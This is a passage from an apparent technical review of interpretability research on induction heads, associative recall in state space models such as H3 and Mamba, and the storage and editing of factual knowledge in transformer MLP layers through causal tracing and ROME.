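The model could still copy English words after either ablation because it has two ways to copy them. With 32 token induction heads ablated, Llama-2-7b paraphrased a sentence it could previously repeat exactly, leaving out the phrase "not without pleasure" but keeping the general meaning. Llama-3-8b rewrote a short Python loop as an equivalent one-line expression. Results were similar for Llama-2-7b, Llama-3-8b and OLMo-2-7b, but ablating token induction heads had a less clear effect in Pythia-6.9b.

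A high induction score doesn't guarantee that a head is necessary, even for literal copying. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) covers eight small open models, in which the best head scored between 0.869 and 0.978 on prefix matching, against about 0.011 for chance. The researchers set the top head's output to zero (zero ablation) and compared the effect on a copying task with the effect of removing random heads. The effect was significant in OPT-125M, Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, but weak or not significant in the GPT-2 family. Where they removed the same layer's MLP instead, the effect was as large or larger. Redundancy may explain the weak results, since GPT-2 small is known to have heads that take over when others fail. Zero ablation is also a crude test, and the comparison with 24 random heads could not yield a p-value below 0.04.

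### Few-shot learning

The dispute is mainly about few-shot learning. In *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, Crosbie and Shutova (2024) tested the role of induction heads in Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B. They ranked all heads by prefix matching on repeated random tokens and replaced the outputs of the top 1% or 3% with their averages. As a control, they ablated equal numbers of randomly chosen heads from the same layers.

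In one of their tasks, the model had to label a sequence of four letters "Foo" if it repeated a pair (X H X H) and "Bar" if it was random. In another, "Foo" stood for a fruit followed by an animal and "Bar" for a piece of furniture followed by a profession. The researchers chose the examples so that a model could not get the answer by matching exact words. The table shows accuracy in percent after ten examples, where guessing would give about 50%.

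| Task and model | No ablation | Top 1% induction | Random 1% | Top 3% induction | Random 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated letters, Llama-3-8B | 91.3 | 59.7 | 85.9 | 51.5 | 79.7 |
| Repeated letters, InternLM2-20B | 88.1 | 73.4 | 86.9 | 72.5 | 84.1 |
| Word pairs, Llama-3-8B | 99.4 | 96.2 | 99.3 | 69.4 | 98.3 |
| Word pairs, InternLM2-20B | 95.6 | 90.0 | 94.6 | 89.1 | 96.3 |

In every row, the induction heads mattered more than random heads, though the size of the effect varied a great deal. Crosbie and Shutova also measured how much ten examples improved accuracy over none on ordinary language tasks. In Llama-3-8B, ablating the top 1% of induction heads removed 63.8% of this benefit on a task about whether sentences are subjective, while ablating random heads removed 11.8%. On a sentiment task, ablating the induction heads removed 113% of the benefit, so the model did worse with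 examples than without them. Hate-speech detection was an exception, where ablating induction heads caused no larger loss than ablating random ones.

Crosbie and Shutova then left the heads in place but blocked their attention to tokens that had followed similar tokens earlier, such as the labels after each colon. On the letter task, blocking this pattern in the top 1% of heads lowered Llama-3-8B's accuracy to 65.3%, close to the 59.7% from removing the heads. In InternLM2-20B, blocking often did more damage than removal. They conclude that the heads depend on this attention pattern. The extra damage may also arise because a head with blocked attention still copies something from the remaining positions.

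In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) reached a different conclusion by separating induction heads from function-vector heads. A function vector is a compact representation of a task, such as giving the opposite of a word. Researchers can extract it from certain heads and add it to another run, and the model then performs the task even without useful examples. Todd et al. and Hendel et al. discovered such vectors independently.

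To find the heads that carry them, Yin and Steinhardt averaged each head's output over many correct prompts for a task. They then shuffled the answers in the prompts, so that the examples no longer showed the task, and replaced the head's output with the average. The head's score is the resulting rise in the probability of the correct answer. This score is meant to find heads that pass on the task, whereas prefix matching is meant to find heads that attend to a particular earlier token.

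In seven of 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, the top 2% of heads by induction score and the top 2% by function-vector score had no heads in common. In the other five models, the two groups overlapped by 5–15%. Yet function-vector heads usually also ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and induction heads ranked about as high on the function-vector score. Ablating induction heads can therefore remove heads that also encode the task.

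To separate the two effects, Yin and Steinhardt ablated induction heads while leaving the top function-vector heads intact, and then did the reverse. They measured accuracy on 19 few-shot tasks with ten examples each. In models with more than a billion parameters, ablating induction heads in this way did about as little harm as ablating random heads. Ablating function-vector heads still lowered accuracy substantially, and the gap between the two ablations grew with model size. In the smallest model, with 70 million parameters, the two ablations had similar effects.

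The result changed when they used the score of Olsson and colleagues, which is the difference in loss between tokens 50 and 500. In models of more than 345 million parameters, induction heads affected this score more than function-vector heads did, although the gap shrank as models got larger. So Olsson and colleagues may have been largely right about the quantity they measured, while few-shot learning depends mostly on other heads.

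The conflict with Crosbie and Shutova is harder to settle. They did not exclude function-vector heads from their ablations, so some of the damage may have come from removing those. Their blocking experiment doesn't rule this out, because a head that collects information about the task may also need to attend to the labels. The tasks differ too. "Foo" and "Bar" appear in the prompt, so a head that attends to the right example can copy the answer. When the task is to give the opposite of a word, the answer may not appear in the prompt, and then a head can't copy it. The two studies also had no model in common. A fairer test would repeat the ablation on the "Foo" and "Bar" tasks in Llama-3-8B, with function-vector heads excluded from the ablation.

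Induction heads may still help models acquire few-shot learning. Yin and Steinhardt found that induction heads appeared in the Pythia models around step 1,000 of 143,000, or about 2 billion tokens into training. This is close to when Olsson and colleagues observed a phase change. Function-vector heads appeared around step 16,000. Many of them had high induction scores early on, which fell as their function-vector scores rose, and no head changed in the opposite direction. Few-shot accuracy began to improve around when induction heads formed and kept rising.

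Yin and Steinhardt suggest that models develop function vectors from induction, a simpler mechanism. They also consider whether these heads perform both functions and only appear to change. That would not easily explain why removing function-vector heads with low induction scores hurts performance so much.

Neither explanation shows that a model has to learn induction first. Researchers can test this by suppressing induction during training. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) describes one such method, HAPAX, for models with 1 and 2.8 billion parameters. HAPAX masks the training loss on tokens that induction would predict correctly. Researchers can then study whether a model still learns tasks that require more than copying.

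Feucht and colleagues took few-shot prompts that asked Llama-2-7b to translate a word from Spanish into Italian, and patched the outputs of concept induction heads into a prompt for translating a different word from Japanese into Chinese. The model then tended to give the Spanish prompt's word in Chinese. Patching function-vector heads between translation prompts instead changed the output language but not the word's meaning. Concept induction heads thus carried the word's meaning, and function-vector heads carried the task. The separation isn't complete, since in both Llama models the head with the highest concept-copying score also had the highest function-vector score.

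Whether induction explains this behaviour depends partly on the definition of induction. Concept induction heads retrieve something from earlier in the prompt, much as Olsson and colleagues suggested for approximate matching. But many of them would score poorly on repeated random tokens, the test that Olsson and colleagues, Crosbie and Shutova, and Yin and Steinhardt all used to identify induction heads.

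## Associative recall in state space models

A state space model (SSM) has to answer a recall query without looking back at the text. It reads one token at a time and carries forward a state, a set of numbers whose size never changes. An attention head, by contrast, keeps a key and a value for every earlier token and can use any of them when the query arrives. Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022), in *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, describe the basic SSM layer with two equations:

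x(i) = A x(i−1) + B u(i)

y(i) = C x(i) + D u(i)

Here u(i) is one entry of the input vector at position i, x(i) is the state and y(i) is the output. Training sets the matrices A, B, C and D, and a layer runs many such systems in parallel, one for each entry of the input vector. Generating a token takes the same memory after 10,000 tokens as after ten, which is a large part of the appeal of SSMs.

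The fixed size makes recall hard because the query could contain any of the keys, so the state has to hold every pair. Koren, Ben-Kish and colleagues (2026), in *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba*, proved that the memory any such model needs grows in proportion to the number of pairs and to the logarithm of the vocabulary size. With 32 pairs and 4,096 possible values, for example, each value takes 12 bits, so the values alone take 384 bits.

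Early SSMs had a further problem, which shows up when one applies the first equation repeatedly:

x(i) = B u(i) + A B u(i−1) + A² B u(i−2) + …

The SSM sums its inputs with weights that depend only on how long ago each token occurred. Unlike attention, it never multiplies one input by another, so it cannot detect whether the current token matches an earlier one.

### The H3 layer

Fu and colleagues used two small tasks to measure these weaknesses. In the induction head task, a special token appears once in a 30-token sequence and again at the end, and the model must give the token that followed it the first time. The associative recall task uses the usual setup with sequences of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of ten. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for two-layer models. S4D and Gated State Spaces were existing SSMs, and H3 is the layer Fu and colleagues designed for these tasks.

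| Model | Induction head task | Associative recall task |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 5.0 | 25.0 |
| S4D | 35.6 | 86.0 |
| Gated State Spaces | 6.8 | 78.0 |
| H3 | 100.0 | 99.8 |
| Attention | 100.0 | 100.0 |

H3 combines two SSMs with two multiplications. As in attention, the layer first computes three signals Q, K and V from its input. With ⊙ for multiplication entry by entry, its output is

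Q ⊙ SSM_diag(SSM_shift(K) ⊙ V)

The shift SSM delays its input, so information about one token is available at the next. The diagonal SSM accumulates its input and can hold it for the rest of the sequence. For example, the layer can recall the pair (a, 3) if K and Q are 1 for the token a and 0 for every other token, and V is the number for a digit and 0 for a letter.

| Token | a | 3 | c | 1 | a |
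|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| K after the shift SSM | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| V | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Product of the two rows above | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After the diagonal SSM | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Q | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Output | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

The first multiplication lets a digit into memory only if the previous token was a, so the 1 after c isn't stored. The second multiplication outputs the stored 3 only when a appears again. The shift SSM does the job of the previous-token head in a transformer's induction circuit, but within the same layer. To store several pairs, a full H3 layer replaces the first multiplication with an outer product of keys and values, as in linear attention.

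Fu and colleagues proved that weights implementing this mechanism exist, but they did not check whether trained H3 layers use it. They also tested whether the design helps with ordinary text. On OpenWebText, with about 125 million parameters and 50 billion training tokens, H3 reached a perplexity of 21.0, compared with 20.6 for a transformer, 24.0 for Gated State Spaces and 24.9 for S4D.

Keeping just two attention layers lowered H3's perplexity to 19.6, better than the transformer's. The same change lowered the perplexity of Gated State Spaces to 19.8, although that model had done badly on both recall tasks. Perhaps the attention layers handled the recall, so the other layers' ability to do it hardly mattered. A larger hybrid H3, with 2.7 billion parameters, also did better than GPT-Neo, a transformer of the same size, with a perplexity of 5.4 against 5.7 on the Pile, a large collection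 of texts.

### Multi-query recall

H3's near-perfect score on associative recall was a poor predictor of recall in real text. In *Zoology*, Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2023) trained 17 language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters on the Pile, and compared attention with gated convolutions, a class in which they include H3, Hyena and RWKV. (This is Simran Arora, not the Aryaman Arora who led *Mechanistic Evaluation of Transformers and State Space Models*.) Gated convolutions combine tokens using filters that stay fixed after training, and multiply the result by a function of the input.

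To find tokens that require recall, they looked for pairs of consecutive tokens that had already occurred in the same text but were rare in the training data. The second token of such a pair is hard to predict from training alone. These tokens made up only 6.4% of the text but accounted for 82% of the average gap between gated convolutions and attention. Among the models with 125 to 170 million parameters, H3 had a perplexity of 6.75 on these tokens and attention had 2.16. On all other tokens, the two were almost equal, at 12.60 and 12.45. An attention model with 70 million parameters predicted the recall tokens better than a Hyena model with 1.4 billion. The criterion is crude, since it misses recall of anything the text rephrases.

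*Zoology* attributes the misleading earlier scores to the design of the task, which had one query at a fixed position and a vocabulary of fewer than 50 symbols. The multi-query version asks for several values in one pass:

A 4 B 3 C 6 F 1 E 2 → A ? C ? F ? E ? B ?

The correct answers are 4, 6, 1, 2 and 3. With a vocabulary of 8,192, two-layer attention models solved this task at every length up to 512 tokens with a width (the number of entries in the residual stream) of only 64. Gated convolutions got above 90% accuracy only if their width was at least the sequence length. *Zoology* attributes this to the distance from a key to its repetition, which varies from one query to the next, while a fixed filter treats each distance the same way for every input.

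This explanation suggests a remedy, which the researchers tested on real text. They added attention to three layers of a simple gated-convolution model, only at tokens that had occurred before. In a model with about 360 million parameters, this closed 85% of the gap on the recall tokens. Attention at randomly chosen positions did not help at that size.

### Where the key meets the value

Accuracy shows which models can recall but not how they do it, so Aryaman Arora and colleagues applied activation patching to seven architectures they trained from scratch. One of these, Mamba, is an SSM whose B, C and decay rate depend on the current token. Before the SSM, each Mamba layer has a short convolution that mixes every token with the three before it. Two others are Based, which alternates short convolutions with linear attention, and BaseConv, the simple gated convolution from *Zoology*.

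Mamba is a natural model to study with interventions. *HiPPO Zoo* (Goffinet, Hanks and Carlson, 2026) points out that such models have no explicit keys and values, which makes their memory hard to isolate.

The task had 8,192 keys and values, with 32 pairs and one query per sequence. Arora and colleagues trained two-layer models with widths from 16 to 256 on about 100,000 sequences, and searched for the best learning rate in each case. They then corrupted the key, which in "A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1 C" means replacing the first C so that C is no longer paired with 3. Finally, they restored the original vector at one position in the input to the second layer and measured the probability of the right answer.

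Restoring the vector at each position tests a different account of what the first layer has done. If restoring it at the 3 recovers the right answer, the first layer has moved information about the key to the value, as in induction. If restoring it at the final C does, the first layer has retrieved the answer, which Arora and colleagues call direct retrieval. If restoring it works only at the first C, the first layer has moved nothing relevant and the second layer does the retrieval. The table gives the probability of the right answer, in percent, at width 256.

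| Architecture | Original | Key corrupted | Restored at key | Restored at value | Restored at query |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 100.0 | 4.8 | 5.3 | 100.0 | 4.3 |
| Based | 98.5 | 7.4 | 8.3 | 98.5 | 7.1 |
| Mamba | 90.3 | 4.9 | 5.3 | 5.4 | 90.3 |
| DeltaNet | 84.8 | 1.3 | 1.1 | 0.5 | 84.7 |
| Hyena | 29.9 | 1.5 | 0.9 | 1.6 | 29.9 |
| BaseConv | 8.5 | 7.8 | 8.1 | 8.3 | 8.2 |
| H3 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 1.0 |

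Attention and Based recovered only at the value, where recovery was complete, while Mamba, DeltaNet and Hyena recovered completely at the query. The one exception for Mamba was the model of width 32, which retrieved in its second layer. BaseConv and H3 had not learned the task, so there was nothing to restore.

A one-layer Mamba was slightly more accurate than a two-layer one (96.25% against 91.25%), while one-layer attention failed. This is consistent with Mamba using direct retrieval, which needs only one layer. Without position embeddings, attention's accuracy fell from 100% to 5.62%, as expected of a mechanism that has to identify the previous token.

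### What the short convolution does

"Direct retrieval" describes where the answer first appears but not how the layer found it. Arora and colleagues suspected that Mamba's short convolution was responsible, because Based also uses one to attach keys to values. They first shortened the convolution from its usual width of four tokens. Mamba still learned the task with a width of two, the smallest that gives a position access to the previous token, but failed almost completely with a width of one or no convolution. Based failed in a similar way when they replaced its short convolution with a long one.

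They then patched the output of the convolution inside the layer. Ten of their Mamba models had learned the task to some extent. The convolution moved the key to its value in only one of them, in the second layer. In the other nine, the first layer's convolution moved the key to the *next key*. In the example, information about the first C ends up at the F. A convolution of width four at the F covers the tokens 2, C, 3 and F, so both halves of the pair are available there and the SSM can store them together.

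Arora and colleagues conclude that Mamba performs induction because it first associates the key with the value and then retrieves the value. This conclusion depends on a broad definition of induction. The behavioural test of Olsson and colleagues can't be applied to Mamba, which has no attention, because it measures attention to the token after an earlier occurrence of the current token. The substantive finding is that the convolution forms the association and the SSM only retrieves it, within a single layer.

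Koren and colleagues reached a similar account by analysing the weights of a simplified Mamba without gates or other nonlinear parts. A convolution of width two puts the previous token beside the current one, and the state then stores and returns the pair as a fast-weight memory does. In the trained model, the matrix that matches keys to queries and the matrix that copies values both had almost exactly the predicted structure. Removing the convolution made recall fail completely. This model combines each key with its value at the value's own position, so recall does not have to go through the next key.

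### Recall from tree-structured text

In these tasks the value always comes right after its key, which suits a short convolution. In ordinary language, the number of words between linked items can vary. For example, to continue "John had chicken and Mary had pork. The chicken was eaten by", a model has to link "chicken" to "John". Arora and colleagues imitated this with a task called Associative Treecall. A random grammar generates each sequence as a tree, and the query tests the link between a symbol and its parent, which need not be adjacent.

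Mamba matched or beat every other architecture at every width. The mechanisms were mostly the same as before. Attention and Based used induction, as BaseConv now did too, and the others used direct retrieval. The contrasts were less sharp, partly because the grammar makes some pairs more likely than others, and a model can guess the likelier ones even after the key is corrupted.

Surprisingly, Mamba still learned the task without its convolution, and at width 256 it scored 93.4%, higher than Based (92.2%). In this version, restoring the vector at the value brought back most of the performance, so the model had learned two-layer induction much as a transformer does. Mamba can therefore solve the task either way, but it tends to use the convolution when keys and values are close together.

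Some of the success on this task came from memorisation. When Arora and colleagues held back 20% of the possible query-answer pairs from training, an attention model of width 256 got 95.62% right on pairs it had seen and 68.12% on new ones. The mechanisms were largely the same for seen and new pairs.

### Architecture or training?

H3 answered 99.8% of the queries correctly in 2022, but on a much harder version of the task in 2025 it gave the right answer a probability of only 1.0%. Random guessing succeeds 25% of the time in the 2022 version, which suggests four possible values and so at most six keys. At two bits per value, the state had to hold about 12 bits. If half of the 8,192 symbols in the 2025 version were values, the state had to hold at least 384 bits.

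Size may not be the whole explanation. The 2025 sequences had only about 66 tokens, so H3 at width 256 easily met the condition from *Zoology* that the width be at least the sequence length. Doubling the width from 128 to 256 also didn't help, though it should have if the models lacked only capacity. Training may have failed to find a solution that the H3 architecture permits.

A similar doubt applies to Mamba. For their simplified model and a single query, Koren and colleagues derived the approximate probability of correct recall:

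p ≈ Φ(√(ND / (P + N)) − √(2 ln V))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, N the state size per channel, D the width, P the number of pairs and V the vocabulary size. With 32 pairs, 8,192 symbols and Mamba's usual state size of 16, the formula predicts 90% accuracy at a width of about 92 and almost 100% at 256. Arora and colleagues' Mamba reached 91.25% at width 256. Koren and colleagues report the best of several training runs because they want to know what a model can store, so the shortfall probably comes from training.

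Okpekpe and Orvieto (2025), in *Revisiting Associative Recall in Modern Recurrent Models*, make this case more generally, using more than 3,000 training runs. On multi-query recall, attention worked over a wide range of learning rates. Mamba and Hyena scored near zero at most rates and close to their best only in a narrow range, which the four rates tried in *Zoology* could miss. With a finer search, Mamba solved the task even when the sequence length was much greater than the model width. Hyena also improved but remained well behind attention at small widths.

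Comparing SSMs and transformers of equal size can also mislead, since SSMs gain more from width and transformers from depth. On a string-copying task, a Mamba with 150 million parameters had 16% accuracy with 24 layers and 100% with 12 wider layers.

Okpekpe and Orvieto also disagree with Arora and colleagues about whether Mamba needs its short convolution. Their one-layer Mamba solved multi-query recall 99% of the time, and 98% without the convolution. One-layer attention rose from 2% to 99% when they added a convolution to its keys. Olsson and colleagues had similarly made induction possible in a single layer by smearing the keys. Both papers agree that a short convolution is enough to supply the association. Okpekpe and Orvieto did not use interventions, and it is unclear how their Mamba attaches keys to values without the convolution.

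Boesch and Wee (2026) tested this disagreement in *Anatomy of Associative Recall in Fixed-State Recurrences*. They trained one-layer models, with and without a convolution of width four, to recall 32 pairs. All the models had a state of 1,024 numbers. The table gives accuracy in percent. Guessing a random value from the prompt would score about 7%.

| Model | With convolution | Without convolution | Without convolution, best of three learning rates |
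|---|---|---|---|
| Gated DeltaNet | 98.3 | 51.8 | 87.0 |
| Mamba-2 | 59.2 | 15.1 | 17.2 |

Tuning recovered most of the performance lost without the convolution in Gated DeltaNet, but almost none of it in Mamba-2. This supports Okpekpe and Orvieto's view that learning rates matter, but for Mamba-type models it favours Arora and colleagues. However, the models had only about 29,000 parameters, and the researchers' own version of Mamba-2 trains less well than the official one.

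Their clearest evidence that training matters comes from another task, in which the model sees four pairs, then a long stretch of distracting tokens, and then the query. Gated DeltaNet with a convolution scored 2.1%, which is about chance. It reached 100% when they started training with short distances between the pairs and the query and gradually lengthened them. Only seven of ten runs succeeded with this schedule, compared with one of ten without it.

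### Retrieval heads in pretrained models

All these models learned a single artificial task. *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models* (Bick, Xing and Gu, 2025) instead studies language models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters. It starts from MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test on which SSMs do worse than transformers of similar quality. The model has to answer with a letter, so it must both identify the right answer and retrieve the matching letter.

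Bick and colleagues found that this retrieval requires two kinds of attention head in Llama-3.1-8B, a transformer. A gather head collects the content of each option at the option's last token. In a later layer, an aggregate head at the end of the prompt attends to these summaries and gives the most weight to the right one. When the researchers cut the model down to its first 18 layers and kept only one head in each of the last two, it still scored 66% on MMLU. Removing either head lowered this score to about 25%, the level of guessing, but barely changed scores on other tests of knowledge.

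The same heads matter for associative recall. The full model was 85.6% accurate at looking up a word in a list of 20 word-number pairs. Accuracy fell to 76% without the gather head and to 62% without the aggregate head.

An SSM has no attention weights, but one can calculate how much each earlier token contributes to each later position and use the results like attention weights. Bick and colleagues used this method to find gather and aggregate heads in two SSMs, Falcon-Mamba-7B and Llamba-8B. The heads were less precise than in transformers and included contributions from neighbouring tokens. In the cut-down Llama, one aggregate head was enough for 98% of the MMLU score, while Llamba needed two for 95% and Falcon-Mamba needed four for 86%.

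A replacement experiment shows how much of the gap this weakness explains. The researchers trained each layer of an SSM separately to imitate the corresponding layer of Llama. The assembled model came close to Llama on tests of knowledge (64% against 69%) but scored much lower on MMLU (33% against 67%). They then restored Llama's original layers one at a time. Most of these changes left the MMLU score the same or lowered it, but restoring layer 17, which contains the main aggregate heads, raised it to 50%. Restoring just one of that layer's heads raised it to 44%.

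Models that mix the two designs seem to learn this division of labour. Zamba2-7B has mostly SSM layers and a few attention layers. Disabling aggregation in nine of its attention heads cut its MMLU score from 64.3% to 34.9%, although all its SSM layers were intact.

Bick and colleagues thus find one mechanism in both architectures where Arora and colleagues found two, and attribute the difference to the set-ups, since shallow models trained on one artificial task may learn something that large language models do not. Arora and colleagues suggest that the two results are linked, because Mamba without convolution also learned two-layer induction on Associative Treecall. Llamba is weak evidence that SSMs develop this mechanism on their own, because its developers trained it to imitate Llama and its gather and aggregate heads are in the same two layers as Llama's. Falcon-Mamba is stronger evidence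 because it was not trained this way.

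## Where factual knowledge is stored: causal tracing and MLP layers

MLP layers are an obvious place to look for a model's stored facts because they hold about two thirds of a typical transformer's parameters. If the residual stream has d entries, an attention sublayer has about 4d² weights and an MLP about 8d². Experiments on many models support the idea that MLP layers help recall facts, mostly at the last token of the subject's name. Much less evidence supports the stronger claim that a given fact is stored in a particular, identifiable layer.

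### MLP layers as key-value memories

In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) examined what the supposed memories contain. Each MLP neuron has a key, its row of W₁, and a value, its column of W₂.

To find out what the keys respond to, Geva and colleagues sampled 160 of the 65,536 neurons in a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles. For each neuron, they collected the 25 sentence beginnings from the training text that activated it most, and asked graduate students to look for patterns. The students found at least one pattern for every neuron, and the patterns covered 65–80% of the sentence beginnings. In the first nine layers, most patterns were superficial, such as ending with the word "substitutes". In later layers, more patterns concerned meaning, such as being about television shows.

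The researchers also projected each value onto the vocabulary and checked whether its top word was the word that followed the text that most activated the neuron. This almost never happened in the first ten layers, and the rate rose to 3.5% in later ones. That is far above chance (0.0004%), but few neurons predict the next word on their own. In at least 68% of cases, a layer's top word was not the top word of any single neuron. The experiment supports the view that MLPs store patterns in text, but it doesn't show that they store facts.

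Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, looked for facts directly. They studied BERT, a 12-layer model that fills in missing words. Let P(x) be the probability of the correct answer when the researchers fix one neuron's activation at x, and let w be its normal activation. The neuron's score is

score = w ∫ P′(αw) dα, with α going from 0 to 1.

For each fact, "Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers" selected the neurons with high attribution scores across many wordings. These averaged about four of BERT's 36,864 MLP neurons per fact, mostly in the top layers. Setting these "knowledge neurons" to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31%. Changing neurons chosen only for high activation had almost no effect.

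The first of these results follows partly from the method, because the integral equals P(w) − P(0), the probability lost when the neuron is set to zero. A test on new text gives more independent evidence. The neurons had an average activation of 0.485 on sentences from the web that mentioned both the subject and the attribute, with the attribute hidden, compared with 0.019 on sentences that mentioned only the subject.

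The method used to locate neurons for facts also locates neurons for grammar. In *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) identified one neuron in BERT for "this" and "that" and another for "these" and "those", both in the same top layers as the neurons for facts. Suppressing the plural neuron also lowered the probability of "scattered", which often precedes plural nouns but doesn't require one. Niu and colleagues conclude that MLP neurons store patterns of word use rather than knowledge. They also found that editing such neurons changed at most 5.2% of the model's choices for grammar. For facts, they cite success rates between 1.66% and 47.86%.

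### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, searched for layers and token positions instead of single neurons. Their method, causal tracing, is activation patching with random noise as the corruption. For the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model should complete with "Seattle", they add noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens. The noise has a standard deviation three times that of the model's token embeddings. They then repeat the corrupted run but restore the residual stream at one layer and one token position to its value from the clean run. The indirect effect of that state is how much restoring it raises the probability of "Seattle", and the average indirect effect (AIE) is the mean over many facts.

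Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL (48 layers, 1.5 billion parameters) completes correctly. Noise reduced the average probability of the correct answer from 27.0% to 8.5%, a loss of 18.6 percentage points before rounding. The table shows how much of this loss different components restored.

| What the researchers restored | Token position | Layer with the largest effect | AIE (percentage points) |
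|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream, one layer | Last subject token | 15 | 8.7 |
| MLP outputs, ten layers | Last subject token | About 17 | 6.6 |
| Attention outputs, ten layers | Last subject token | Not reported | 1.6 |
| Attention outputs, ten layers | Last token of the prompt | About 32 | 8.0 |

Restoring a single vector at the end of the subject's name recovered almost half of the lost probability. Meng and colleagues call this the early site. They had expected an effect at the late site, at the end of the prompt, because the model makes its prediction there. They restored MLP and attention outputs ten adjacent layers at a time because restoring single layers had almost no effect. The MLP peak at layer 17 is therefore the combined effect of layers 13 to 22.

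A further experiment tested whether the early site depends on MLPs. The researchers restored the residual stream at the last subject token but held the MLP outputs at that position at their corrupted values. States in the lowest layers then lost their effect, while states in higher layers kept most of theirs. Doing the same with the attention outputs caused no comparable change. This suggests that clean information about the subject must pass through the middle MLP layers before the model can use it to recall the fact.

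On this basis, Meng and colleagues proposed that middle MLP layers recall the subject's properties at its last token and that attention in later layers copies the result to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any of the middle MLP layers could store any fact equally well. Some individual prompts differed from the average pattern. For "Windows Media Player", the token "Windows" mattered most for recalling the manufacturer, and for "Mitsubishi Electric", recalling the headquarters did not depend on "Electric".

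### Editing a fact with ROME

Causal tracing intervenes on activations, but the hypothesis is about what the weights store. Meng and colleagues therefore developed Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which changes one fact by changing one MLP matrix, W₂. They treat this matrix as a linear associative memory, like the fast-weight matrices that store key-value pairs. Here a key is the whole vector of neuron activations, σ(W₁z), rather than a row of W₁, and its value is the vector that W₂ outputs for it.

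Let W be the current W₂, and let the columns of K and V be the keys and values it already stores. To insert a new pair (k*, v*), ROME finds the matrix Ŵ that minimises the error ‖ŴK − V‖ and satisfies Ŵk* = v* exactly. The solution is

Ŵ = W + Λ (C⁻¹k*)ᵀ

Λ = (v* − Wk*) / [(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ k*]

The matrix C = KKᵀ describes which directions are most common among the stored keys, and the researchers estimate it from Wikipedia text. Multiplying Ŵ by k* cancels the denominator of Λ and gives Wk* + (v* − Wk*) = v*, so the solution maps k* to v* as required. The update has rank one because it is the outer product of two vectors. If C is the identity matrix and k* has length one, the update equals DeltaNet's with β = 1.

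An example with invented numbers shows what C does. Suppose keys have two entries, and the two entries of a value give the strength of "Seattle" and "Paris". The Space Needle has the key k* = (0.6, 0.8), another Seattle landmark has the key (1, 0), and the matrix W with rows (1, 0.5) and (0, 0) returns (1, 0) for both. The edit should move only the Space Needle to Paris, so v* is (0, 1) and v* − Wk* is (−1, 1). Suppose also that C is diagonal with entries 9 and 1, because the first entry of a stored key is usually much larger in magnitude than the second.

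| | Space Needle: Seattle, Paris | Other landmark: Seattle, Paris |
|---|---|---|
| Before the edit | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Update that ignores C | 0, 1 | 0.4, 0.6 |
| ROME | 0, 1 | 0.90, 0.10 |

Without C, the edit also moves the other landmark to Paris, because the two keys overlap. With C, ROME makes most of the change along the second entry of the key, which few stored pairs use. C⁻¹k* is (0.067, 0.8) and its product with k* is 0.68, so the other landmark's value changes by only 0.067/0.68, or about 0.10 of the difference. A stored pair with the key (0, 1) would change much more.

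In a real model, the researchers compute k* by averaging the neuron activations at the subject's last token over 50 prompts, each with a different short random text before the subject. They use gradient descent to find v*, an MLP output that makes the model give the new answer while changing its predictions after "Space Needle is a" as little as possible.

To test the edits, Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a dataset of 21,919 false statements, such as "Pierre Curie's area of work is medicine". An edit is effective if the model then gives the new answer a higher probability than the true one. It generalises if the same holds for rephrased prompts. Specificity is the share of prompts about similar subjects for which the model still gives the true answer the higher probability. The table shows results in percent for 7,500 edits to GPT-2 XL, and the overall score is the harmonic mean of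 the three measures.

| Method | Efficacy | Generalisation | Specificity | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 | 30.5 |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 | 65.1 |
| Fine-tuning with limited weight changes | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 | 66.9 |
| Knowledge neurons | 28.7 | 28.0 | 72.9 | 35.6 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 | 89.2 |

ROME was the only method that did well on all three measures, and its overall score on GPT-J was similar (91.5). The measures are lenient, though, since the new answer only has to be more probable than the true answer. On average, the new answer was more probable by 97.9 percentage points on the original prompt but by only 62.7 on rephrased ones. Volunteers who compared ROME with limited fine-tuning found ROME's text more consistent with the new fact but less fluent.

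Harder tests show that the edits are narrower than the scores suggest. After Niu and colleagues used ROME to change the capital of Canada to Rome, GPT-2 XL still completed "Rome is the capital of" with "Italy". After an edit made the model recommend a lawyer for a toothache, it still recommended a dentist for tooth pain. Meng and colleagues had already noted that ROME changes a fact in only one direction, so the reverse statement needs a separate edit. ROME thus changes what the model recalls about a subject in a particular wording or close paraphrase. This shows that an MLP can hold such an association, but not that it holds the fact in a form the model can use with other prompts.

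### Does tracing show where to edit?

Meng and colleagues also tried ROME at every combination of layer and token position in GPT-2 XL. Edits worked best at the last subject token and generalised best around layer 18, close to the MLP peak from causal tracing. They took this as confirmation that the facts were stored there. But both results are averages over many facts, so they don't show that the layer with the strongest tracing effect for a given fact is the best one for editing it.

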